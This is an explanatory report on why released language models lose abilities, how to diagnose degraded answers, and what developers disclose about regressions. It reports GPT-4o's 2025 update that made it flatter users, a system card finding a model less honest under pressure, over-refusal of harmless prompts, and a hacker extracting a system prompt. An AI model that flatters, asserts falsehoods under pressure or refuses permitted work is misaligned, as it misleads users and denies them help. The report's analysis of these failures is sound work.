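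Distillation gave the best balance of the three methods that leave a single set of weights. As in MOPD, the checkpoint from the end of each stage was the teacher for that stage's prompts. In a trial on search, the usual reverse divergence made the student's answers run on until they hit the length limit, and its score fell to zero. The researchers fixed this by adding a forward divergence wherever the teacher was uncertain, which keeps the student from settling on one option too early.

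SFT on the specialists' answers recovered more search ability but lowered the instruction score by 31 points. This drop is hard to explain, because about 40% of the examples came from the instruction specialist.

Averaging did badly partly because each checkpoint contains the changes from all the stages before it. An equal average of the four checkpoints keeps all of the mathematics change, three quarters of the search change, half of the shop change and a quarter of the instruction change.

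The last version comes closest to the specialists. Wang and colleagues froze a shared model, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task with RL, and chose which adapter to run based on the available tools and instructions. Training one adapter leaves the others unchanged, which stops damage from accumulating in the adapters. They did not test the design on conversations that mix several kinds of work.

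A repair also has to preserve the newest skill. In a separate test, the model that had just finished the shop stage was trained with the search checkpoint as its only teacher. Its search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but its shop score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. Four of the repaired model's other scores exactly match the SFT row of the main results, so the figures may include a copying error.

### Five domains and a budget for old ones

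In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on five domains in sequence: logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. At each stage, the model learned by on-policy distillation from a publicly available specialist model that other developers had trained from the same starting model.

Without protection, the student that learned in sequence averaged 42.9 on 14 benchmarks at the end. A student that learned from all five specialists in one joint stage averaged 49.0, a gap of 6.2 points before rounding. After only three domains, the gap was 2.9 points on the nine benchmarks for those domains. This suggests that the damage grew, although the two gaps were measured on different sets of benchmarks.

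The damage grew unevenly here too. The average on the logic, mathematics and code benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 39.5 during the safety stage, then recovered to 45.5 during the instruction stage. Some of the losses reflected only a change in answer format. After learning mathematics, the student put its answers to a logic test in a box, as mathematics problems require, and left out the "ANSWER:" line that the scoring program looked for. Its score on that test fell by 7.4 points between the first and third stages under the official scoring, but rose by 2.0 points when Qiu also counted the boxed answers.

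Qiu's main remedy is a form of replay. During each new stage, some training steps use prompts from earlier domains, with the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. The developer doesn't need stored answers or the old specialist models.

The result depends on how many replay steps the old domains get. With a shared budget of seven steps per stage, each domain's share shrinks as domains accumulate, and safety got only one step in the whole sequence. The shared budget recovered 3.8 of the 6.2 points. Giving every old domain seven steps in every stage recovered 5.8, averaged over two training runs. Spreading the steps evenly also matters. Giving each old domain three steps from the third stage on used only 34 replay steps in total, compared with 28 for the shared budget, and scored 1.5 points higher.

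Qiu also tested a repair at the end of the unprotected sequence, using the checkpoints from the five stages as teachers. It recovered 5.9 points over two runs, about the same as the larger replay budget. The shared budget was 1.2 points better than this repair after three stages but 2.0 points worse after five. A developer who compares methods over only two or three updates could therefore choose one that does worse over a longer sequence.

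Protecting old skills slightly reduced what the model learned in the newest domain. In the fifth stage, the larger budget used 28 steps on old domains and 21 on instruction following, and the instruction score was 1.2 points lower than with the shared budget. The final repair lowered the instruction score by about one point. In that repair, the teacher for the newest domain is a copy of the model from when the repair began, so it provides nothing new to learn, while training on the other teachers moves the weights in other directions.

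The larger budget also becomes expensive. If each old domain gets b steps in every stage, the total after K stages is

b · K(K − 1)/2.

With b = 7, replay would take a total of 70 steps after five stages and 735 after fifteen, compared with 315 steps on new material over the same fifteen stages. The fifteenth stage alone would have 98 replay steps and 21 steps on new material.

Replay preserves a specialist's faults as well as its skills. The safety specialist answered only 25% of harmless questions that look dangerous, while the unprotected student, which had forgotten much of its safety training, answered 95%. With the larger replay budget or the final repair, students answered at most 27%. When Qiu weighted refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones equally, the ranking of the protection methods reversed. The shared budget scored 2.7 points above no protection, the larger budget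 1.7 and the repair 1.1. A developer should therefore correct a specialist's faults before using replay to preserve what the student learned from it.

### When merging wins

TIES merging, which involves no further training, had the best average. It keeps the largest 20% of each specialist's weight changes and follows the majority where they disagree on direction. Merging all five specialists at once scored 52.3, compared with 49.2 for the best trained model.

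Specialists often become available one at a time, so Qiu also merged them one by one. The resulting model averaged 50.4, still higher than any trained model, so a developer who compared only the averages would have released it. But it answered only 19.6% of a set of harmful prompts safely, compared with 91.1% for the model trained with the larger replay budget.

The conditions also favoured merging, because the changes that turned the starting model into the five specialists were only 0.04% to 0.50% of the size of its weights. More heavily trained specialists, like DeepSeek's, may differ too much to merge well. Merging checkpoints from the student's own training stages scored 47.7, about a point below the repair by distillation.

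### Repairs in large training pipelines

Some developers of larger models include a step to repair forgetting within the post-training of a single version. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University that went through SFT and then RL, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and then for general use. Its developers warn that such a sequence can cause "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities".

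The developers' last stage, cross-stage distillation, uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, with prompts from each teacher's RL data. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". The developers say the stage recovers lost skills quickly, but they give no before-and-after scores when describing it.

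Nvidia's first *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a sequence of RL stages rarely harmed earlier skills. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used more kinds of task in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and found that a good order of stages reduces forgetting but "does not fully eliminate capability drift". Some of the RL shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, and training on human preferences could weaken instruction following.

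They put a distillation stage after two RL stages and before four more. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from just after SFT, before any RL. In a test with mathematics prompts alone, 30 steps of distillation raised the score on AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0, the teacher's level. Continuing RL from the same starting point for 25 steps raised it only to 91.0.

The distillation stage added skills as well as restoring them, because a second teacher had been trained separately on human preferences. On difficult chat prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RL on human preferences reached 80.7 in 160 steps.

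The finished 30-billion-parameter model kept the first skill it was trained on with RL, which was following instructions. It scored 83.1 on IFBench after the first RL stage and 82.9 at the end, six stages later. Yang and colleagues do not report results for the same sequence without distillation, so it is unclear how much distillation helped.

### Three release policies

These results are relevant to whether a developer should restart from the base model or continue from the released one. A developer who continues can use replay during each update, or train without it and repair the model before release. The scores below come from Qiu's experiment, in which joint training stands in for a restart.

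| Policy | What the developer must keep | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Base model, and the data, graders and training environments or specialists for every skill | 49.0 |
| Continue with replay | Latest model and prompts for every old skill | 49.0 with the larger budget, 46.7 with the shared one |
| Continue and repair | A checkpoint or specialist for every old skill, and prompts for each | 48.6 |

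A restart, the larger replay budget and a repair score too similarly to rank, so the choice should depend on cost and on what the developer still has. For agent tasks, all three policies also need working software environments, because the model must act in them to produce output for the teacher to score. Training on single steps from recorded tasks, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, avoids part of this requirement.

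Even restarting from the base model can cause regressions. Nemotron-Cascade 2 began from the same base model as Nvidia's earlier Nemotron 3 Nano and reused much of that model's training data. It beat the earlier model on nearly every test but scored lower on translation, at 84.1 compared with 86.2.

Restarting from the base model also works poorly for skills with little stored data. Wang and colleagues trained both the base model and the final model from their sequence on the specialists' answers. The two scored similarly on mathematics and search, and the restarted model was better at following instructions (61.6 compared with 54.0). But on the shop test, the restarted model scored 5.9 and the continued model scored 25.0. Shop tasks made up 3.5% of the examples, and the continued model had already been trained on them with RL.

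The number of training steps differs more between methods when each stage is a separate release. With Qiu's settings, restarting for each of fifteen releases would take about 2,520 steps, because every release trains on all the domains so far. Continuing with the larger replay budget would take about 1,050. A single repair after the fifteenth stage needs only 105 extra steps, but customers would have used fourteen damaged versions by then. Repairing before every release brings the total to about 1,150 steps, so repair no longer takes fewer steps than replay.

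A large developer can store old checkpoints without much difficulty. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and fifteen copies take up about 22 terabytes. Access is a bigger obstacle for a company that adapts someone else's released model. It usually has no earlier checkpoints from that model's training, so the released model is the only teacher it has for the old skills. Replay suits such a company best, provided it can write prompts that cover those skills.

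A developer with its own checkpoints can combine replay with a later repair, which scored between 49.1 and 49.2 in Qiu's experiment. Qiu also proposes grouping updates into segments of about five, with replay inside each segment and a repair at its end. Each repair would use the last repaired model as the teacher for everything older. This would limit both the replay steps and the number of stored checkpoints, but Qiu has not tested it.

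### Longer sequences and larger models

Five updates may be too few to expose a weakness of replay. The teacher in replay is always the previous version of the model, so each new version can inherit small losses from the last. If each update kept 98% of a skill, 92% would remain after four updates but only 74% after fifteen. Qiu cites work by Meng and colleagues that found weak evidence of this. With three tasks, the latest checkpoint taught the old tasks as well as any earlier one, but with eight, it taught them slightly worse than the checkpoints saved after each task.

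Other evidence favours protecting the model during training over repairing it at the end. Qiu also cites *CIDER* (2026), a study of robot control in which a model that kept practising under its previous version still had a 100% success rate after six stages. Combining separately trained specialist models once at the end gave 51.3%. It is unclear whether language models would show the same difference over longer sequences.

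The results may also depend on the order of training. Each language-model experiment tested only one order, and both ended with instruction following, which recovered some of the performance lost earlier. If Wang and colleagues had stopped one stage sooner, they would have reported a mathematics score below the base model's. Their experiment and Qiu's also added a different skill at each stage, so they provide little evidence about a product such as Cursor's Composer, whose frequent updates all train on similar work.

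No comparable evidence exists for the largest models. GLM-5's developers considered cumulative loss serious enough to add a training stage to counter it, but they do not report how large the loss was. The controlled comparisons of replay and repair used models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and studies of single updates disagree about whether larger models forget less.

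## When a released model gets worse, how can the cause be found?

Further training is only one reason a released model may start giving worse answers. Its answers also depend on the instructions the developer places before each conversation, how long the model may reason, and the software and chips that run it, all of which the developer can change while leaving the weights the same. Over time, users also bring harder tasks or notice faults they overlooked in the first weeks. A wave of complaints is therefore weak evidence of what caused it.

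### What each cause would look like

Users reach a model through the developer's own app or through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Many developers also offer dated snapshots, versions they promise not to change. Investigators can tell many of the possible causes apart by comparing the app with the API, and one snapshot with another.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
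|---|---|---|
| New weights | Two snapshots differ on the same prompts with the same settings | Models with different weights decline on the same day |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The app declines but the API does not, and adding the instructions to API requests reproduces the decline | API requests with the user's own instructions decline equally |
| Routing between models or servers | Some sessions are normal and others are bad throughout | All sessions decline by about the same amount |
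| Reasoning budget | The model reasons for less time, and a higher setting restores the old quality | Answers are worse although the model reasons as long as before |
| Numerical precision | The same weights and prompt give different token probabilities on different chips | The probabilities match |
| Other serving faults | Strange errors begin when the developer changes its software, and stop when it reverses the change | The decline is equally large at other companies that host the model |
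| Changed expectations or tasks | Old prompts still get answers as good as the saved ones | Old prompts get worse answers |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. A new version often comes with a new system prompt and a new default reasoning setting, so two snapshots compared inside an app may differ in more than their weights. Only the developer can run some of the tests, such as comparing probabilities across chips.

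### A changed habit that looked like a lost ability

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so changes in users' expectations could not explain the differences they found. In one test, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

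The first version of the paper used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. On a test with only primes, this switch looks like a large drop in accuracy. In their view, neither version of GPT-4 could actually work out whether a number was prime, so no ability had been lost.

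The figures above come from the revised paper, which added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They support the objection for the June version but not for the March version. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and always giving the same answer scores about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The March version scored much higher, and its written steps helped, since it scored only 59.6% without them.

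The two teams probably disagree because they tested different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. By a rough count, only about one in twenty of those composites has no prime factor below 30. March GPT-4 could recognize that 9,175 is divisible by 5, even if, for harder numbers, it described checks it had not done.

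By June the model had stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt still asked for them, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. The update had therefore removed a useful habit. To find out whether the June model could still work step by step, a tester could write the first step of its answer and let it continue.

The programming test is a clearer case. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which the testing program could not run. When everything but the code was removed, the score instead rose from 52% to 70%. Formatting can also produce false gains. GPT-4's score in a question-answering program rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had given right answers in a form the program could not read.

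Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. In this case, a company could strip the marks or change its prompt. Zou later told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The study also tested whether randomness could explain the changes, a check that many complaints about worsening models lack. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness could explain only a small part of the change.

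The model behind an API name can change while the name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name, which OpenAI could point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

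### GPT-4o and the changes that passed alone

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI traced the fault mainly to training. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Testing each change separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1.0 for flattery, and three new changes each add 0.4 for it. The net reward for flattery is −0.6 with any one change but +0.2 with all three, so training with all three encourages flattery.

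OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had added as a reward, so a model that had learned to please the people who give ratings would tend to pass.

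Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

Another possible cause is the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing it, compared it with the prompt used after the rollback, and found differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday, so the two prompts would probably differ whatever caused the flattery. OpenAI could settle the question by running the new weights with the old prompt and the old weights with the new prompt, but users of the app could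 not run this test.

OpenAI reports that the Sunday prompt edit removed much of the harm. This shows that a prompt can suppress flattery, but the flattery may still have come from training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to work on both prompts and training.

The company concluded that behaviour problems should be able to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to offer an early trial to users who opt in.

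### Claude's serving faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first bug, which began on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, while others saw nothing wrong.

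A fault like this barely changes the average score. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on the affected requests, the overall score falls by 1.6 points when 16% of requests are affected and by 0.08 points when 0.8% are. Scores on two samples of 1,000 questions can easily differ by 1.6 points by chance.

The second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors. Such symptoms point to a fault in how the model is run, since training would rarely produce them so suddenly.

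The third involved numerical precision. The models calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the chips worked naturally in 32 bits, and a compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits and left others in 16. The 16-bit format stores both 0.400 and 0.401 as about 0.4004, so two tokens with those probabilities would be tied in a 16-bit step but not in a 32-bit one. When steps gave different results for which token was most likely, that token could be dropped from the choices.

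Anthropic had hidden this problem with a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic switched to an exact search.

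Several observations count against new weights as the cause. The faults affected models of different sizes and generations, including Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, and ended when the software changes were reversed. Other hosts were almost unaffected, with misrouting reaching at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who had sent the same prompts to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic and through Google would have had good evidence that the weights were not the cause.

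Anthropic kept searching after it found one cause. On September 9, it announced in a status page post, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it reported that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. Privacy rules had kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that went wrong, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so they did not show up in the benchmarks.

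Anthropic responded mainly by running more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary software tests for the compiler bug. His objection is reasonable, because a program can compare the approximate search with an exact one and find every dropped token, while a benchmark reveals the fault only when it makes a final answer wrong.

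### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again blames three separate changes.

| Change | In effect | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive |
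| System prompt limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The API was unaffected, which suggests that the cause was in the product rather than the weights. Anthropic made the first change deliberately to shorten long waits, after its tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort.

The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to confirm it.

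The third was an instruction to the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then used a broader set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. Ablation is the most direct way to test a system prompt.

Stella Laurenzo, a user, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. According to InfoQ (2026), her audit found that Claude was reasoning less and more often editing code without studying it first. This is much better evidence than a user's impression, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. Both the lower effort setting and the deletion bug could produce this pattern. The dates could distinguish them, because the lower setting should affect all sessions using the default from March 4, while from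 March 26 the bug should affect only sessions resumed after a long break.

### A skill that the developer neglected

Sometimes a new model is worse at something because its developer prioritized other abilities. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why GPT-5.2 wrote less readable prose than GPT-4.5. Altman replied that the company had "screwed that up". It had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another" (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*).

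This is a regression between products, and the explanation is about where the company put its attention, so it does not establish that training on code damaged the model's writing. OpenAI could check by testing GPT-5.2's checkpoints. If the early ones wrote well and the later ones did not, the later training interfered with writing. If none wrote well, OpenAI had taught the skill less. More data and better rewards for writing would suit a skill that was taught less, while interference might also need replay or a separate teacher.

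Altman made a similar admission in November 2026, saying the GPT-6.2 models were very smart but needed work to make them "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions and complains that the model often misjudges what the user wants. Those reactions describe a real problem for users, but they don't measure whether the model is worse than the previous version.

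### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and praise turned to complaints within days. On September 15, a Chinese technology column, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), described forum claims that the model had become less intelligent. Users in the Chinese-speaking world were reportedly affected most, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The column suggested that a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits might be the cause.

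It gave no error rates, no comparison with the model's first days and no count of rerouted requests. It recommended a web page that tries to identify the model. The user gives Astra three random challenges and pastes the replies into the page. Language models are bad at choosing random numbers, and different models pick different numbers too often, so the replies can reveal which model wrote them.

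The idea is sound, but a short test gives weak evidence. Suppose Astra picks 7 in 60% of cases and a weaker model in 30%, and each challenge yields one number. The chance of three replies without a 7 is 6.4% for Astra and 34.3% for the weaker model. If OpenAI reroutes one request in ten to the weaker model, a user who gets this result is still about 63% likely to have used Astra. Longer challenges would give better evidence, but a new system prompt or reasoning setting might change how often a model picks each number, so the test also needs fresh reference answers from a known version.

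The claim about Chinese-speaking users combines language with location. A tester could send the same questions in Chinese and in English, from accounts inside and outside the region. If quality depends on the account's location in both languages, routing becomes a more likely cause. If quality depends on the language, the model itself may be weaker in Chinese.

OpenAI's known statements neither confirm nor rule out rerouting. Altman apologised for a messy launch, but 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车，Altman紧急道歉* (2026) shows that the apology was about paying customers having to wait for access. On September 15 OpenAI also released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex software, and 快科技 reports that some users found that it helped partially. If that is right, part of the problem was in the app. But the column quotes no explanation from OpenAI, and people who have just installed a fix may expect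 better answers.

A status page may not help either. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened the entry *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed three parts of the API and, in its first minutes, gave no cause. The page's figures cover availability, averaged over all models and customers, so a server that promptly returns a bad answer counts as available.

### A diagnostic sequence for an outside user

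Someone with only API access can exclude several causes in an afternoon, provided they have kept some old prompts and answers.

1. **Rerun the saved prompts.** Use the same model name, instructions, temperature and reasoning effort. If the answers are as good as the saved ones, the likelier explanations are harder tasks, higher expectations or a change in the app.
2. **Measure the noise.** Run the whole set twice on the same day and count how many answers differ. Only changes well beyond that number need an explanation, and a paired test shows whether losses outnumber gains.
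3. **Read the failures.** Sort them into wrong answers, refusals, unreadable formats, cut-off text and stray characters. Formats and refusals suggest changed behaviour, while stray characters suggest a serving fault.
4. **Change one setting at a time.** Raise the reasoning effort, then ask for written steps, then simplify the instructions. A setting that restores the old quality shows that the ability survives, and it may serve as a repair.
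5. **Look for bad sessions.** Send the prompts in many new sessions at different hours. If a fault affects a share p of requests at random, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) requests give a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. That is 18 requests for a fault that affects 16% of them, and 373 for one that affects 0.8%.
6. **Try another host.** If the same version does well at a different cloud company, the first host's servers or settings are the likely cause.
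7. **Compare snapshots.** If the old snapshot still performs as it used to and the new one does worse with identical settings, the new version is probably responsible. An outsider cannot separate its weights from hidden instructions or software that came with it, so the next step is to send the developer the failing prompts, with dates and request numbers.

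## What must developers disclose about regressions, and what should they?

Developers often measure a regression before any customer notices it. No rule in force in December 2026 requires them to publish a list of the ordinary skills a new version has lost. Several rules require reports about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and some developers voluntarily report more.

### What system cards report

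A system card, or model card, is a developer's description of a model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have stricter and looser safeguards respectively, is more than 200 pages long and lists several regressions in its opening summary. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure. When the harm seemed low, it more often followed a system prompt that told it to assert something false.

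Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on which older model the developer compares the new one with. In Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, so by this measure it is a slight regression for customers moving from Opus 5. Anthropic reports both comparisons. A developer that reported only one could choose whether its new model appeared better or worse.

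Anthropic also reports some of the detail that an average would leave out. Without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 answered more of the factual questions than Mythos 5 did, getting more right and more wrong. Its net score was lower, but by less than the margin of error. These figures are totals, so they don't show how many questions Mythos 5 answered correctly and Mythos 5.1 got wrong.

Anthropic tests the final snapshot of the model unless it states otherwise. This matters because the last stages of training can cause regressions. Nvidia, for example, saw some of its model's scores peak and then decline during distillation.

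Other Anthropic cards use different comparisons. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but compares its overall capability with Fable 5's, which was Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time.

These cards reveal much less about causes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the November card and those in earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Mythos 5. An outsider can therefore learn that a model became less honest under pressure without learning whether the cause was a new reward, interference from other training or a different base model.

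OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results is good practice, because a model can improve on either one just by refusing more or fewer requests overall.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a dated change log. Six days after publishing the card, the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

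The most informative baseline for a fine-tuned model is the model it came from. OpenAI used the original gpt-oss models as the baseline in its safety tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that it trained to classify content under a written policy. A difference in the scores can therefore be attributed to the extra training.

Google also disclosed in 2025 that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on two automatic safety tests, by 4.1% with text prompts and 9.6% with images. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), model cards should cover known limitations and safety performance, and Google may update them as it revises a model. Google DeepMind (2026) says it built Gemini Robotics-ER 2 from Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training data on physical tasks. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card for the architecture and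 data processing.

The index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives only the latest date for each card, so it doesn't show what Google changed. It lists Gemini 4 Argon but not Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon. The newest entry is from November 5, and Google released Neon on November 18, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, so Google may not have added Neon's card yet. Google released Carbon in October, but only to selected users.

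### Release notes, version names and retirement

Launch announcements focus on improvements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by listing better coding, reasoning and vision, up to 30% more speed, and a lower price. Anthropic published a table of fourteen benchmarks within a minute of announcing the model (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, 2026). Fourteen benchmarks can cover only a small part of what customers use a model for.

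For many customers, a stable version name is more useful than another benchmark. Fable 5.2 has its own identifier in the API, so a company can send the same prompts to versions 5.1 and 5.2 while both are available. When a developer moves an existing name to new weights, customers can compare the new model only with answers they saved from the old one. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations.

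Developers can also reduce a model's abilities on purpose. In the first version of Fable 5's *System Card*, Anthropic described new safeguards that would make the model less effective on requests aimed at building competing frontier models, and said users would not be able to see them. An engineer who got poor training code from the model could not have told whether these safeguards or forgetting was the cause. Two days later, Anthropic noted in the change log of the *System Card* (2026) that the earlier text had described the initial version of the safeguards.

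Customers can go back to an old version only until the developer retires it, so the notice period determines how much warning they get. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and in November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back, but doesn't give customers the right to use that model.

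The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on what they disclose. Its first edition in 2023 gave points for a versioning protocol, a change log and a policy on retiring models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed the questions and the set of companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The index is a weak guide to regressions because a company can publish a detailed change log that mentions only improvements.

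### What the rules require

The rules below differ in who must report and what counts as a new model, but nearly all of them are about severe risks.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does a fine-tuned update trigger it? | Must the developer report lost ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Yes, if it materially undermines the safety case | Only if it affects systemic risk |
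| EU guidelines for outside modifiers | In use | Only above about a third of the original training compute | Only as part of general documentation |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the developer considers the model "substantially modified" | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | As in California | No |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | It covers monitoring during training and deployment | No |

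The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the original developer does to a model after starting the main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A version that the developer fine-tunes later is therefore legally the same model, but the developer must keep the documentation up to date.

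Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a safety report for each model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish reassessing the model before releasing the update.

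An updated report must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The public is entitled to much less, since the code calls for signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Suppose an update makes a model more willing to help with a cyberattack and also worse at Finnish. Only the first change could require a new safety report. The Act itself comes closer to covering the decline in Finnish, because it requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. That information should arguably include a large loss of ability in a supported language, but the Act does not require a comparison with the previous version.

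An outside company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on none of these duties. The Commission's guidelines treat the company as the provider of a general-purpose model only if its modification used more than a third of the compute of the original training. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took

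6 · (70 · 10⁹) · (15 · 10¹²) = 6.3 · 10²⁴ operations,

so the threshold for an outside modifier is 2.1 · 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 · 10¹⁹, about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to the resulting damage. In Guo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples was enough to make Qwen2.5 7B answer most harmful prompts. A compute threshold exempts small companies from paperwork, but it also exempts the kind of fine-tuning that most often weakens refusals unintentionally.

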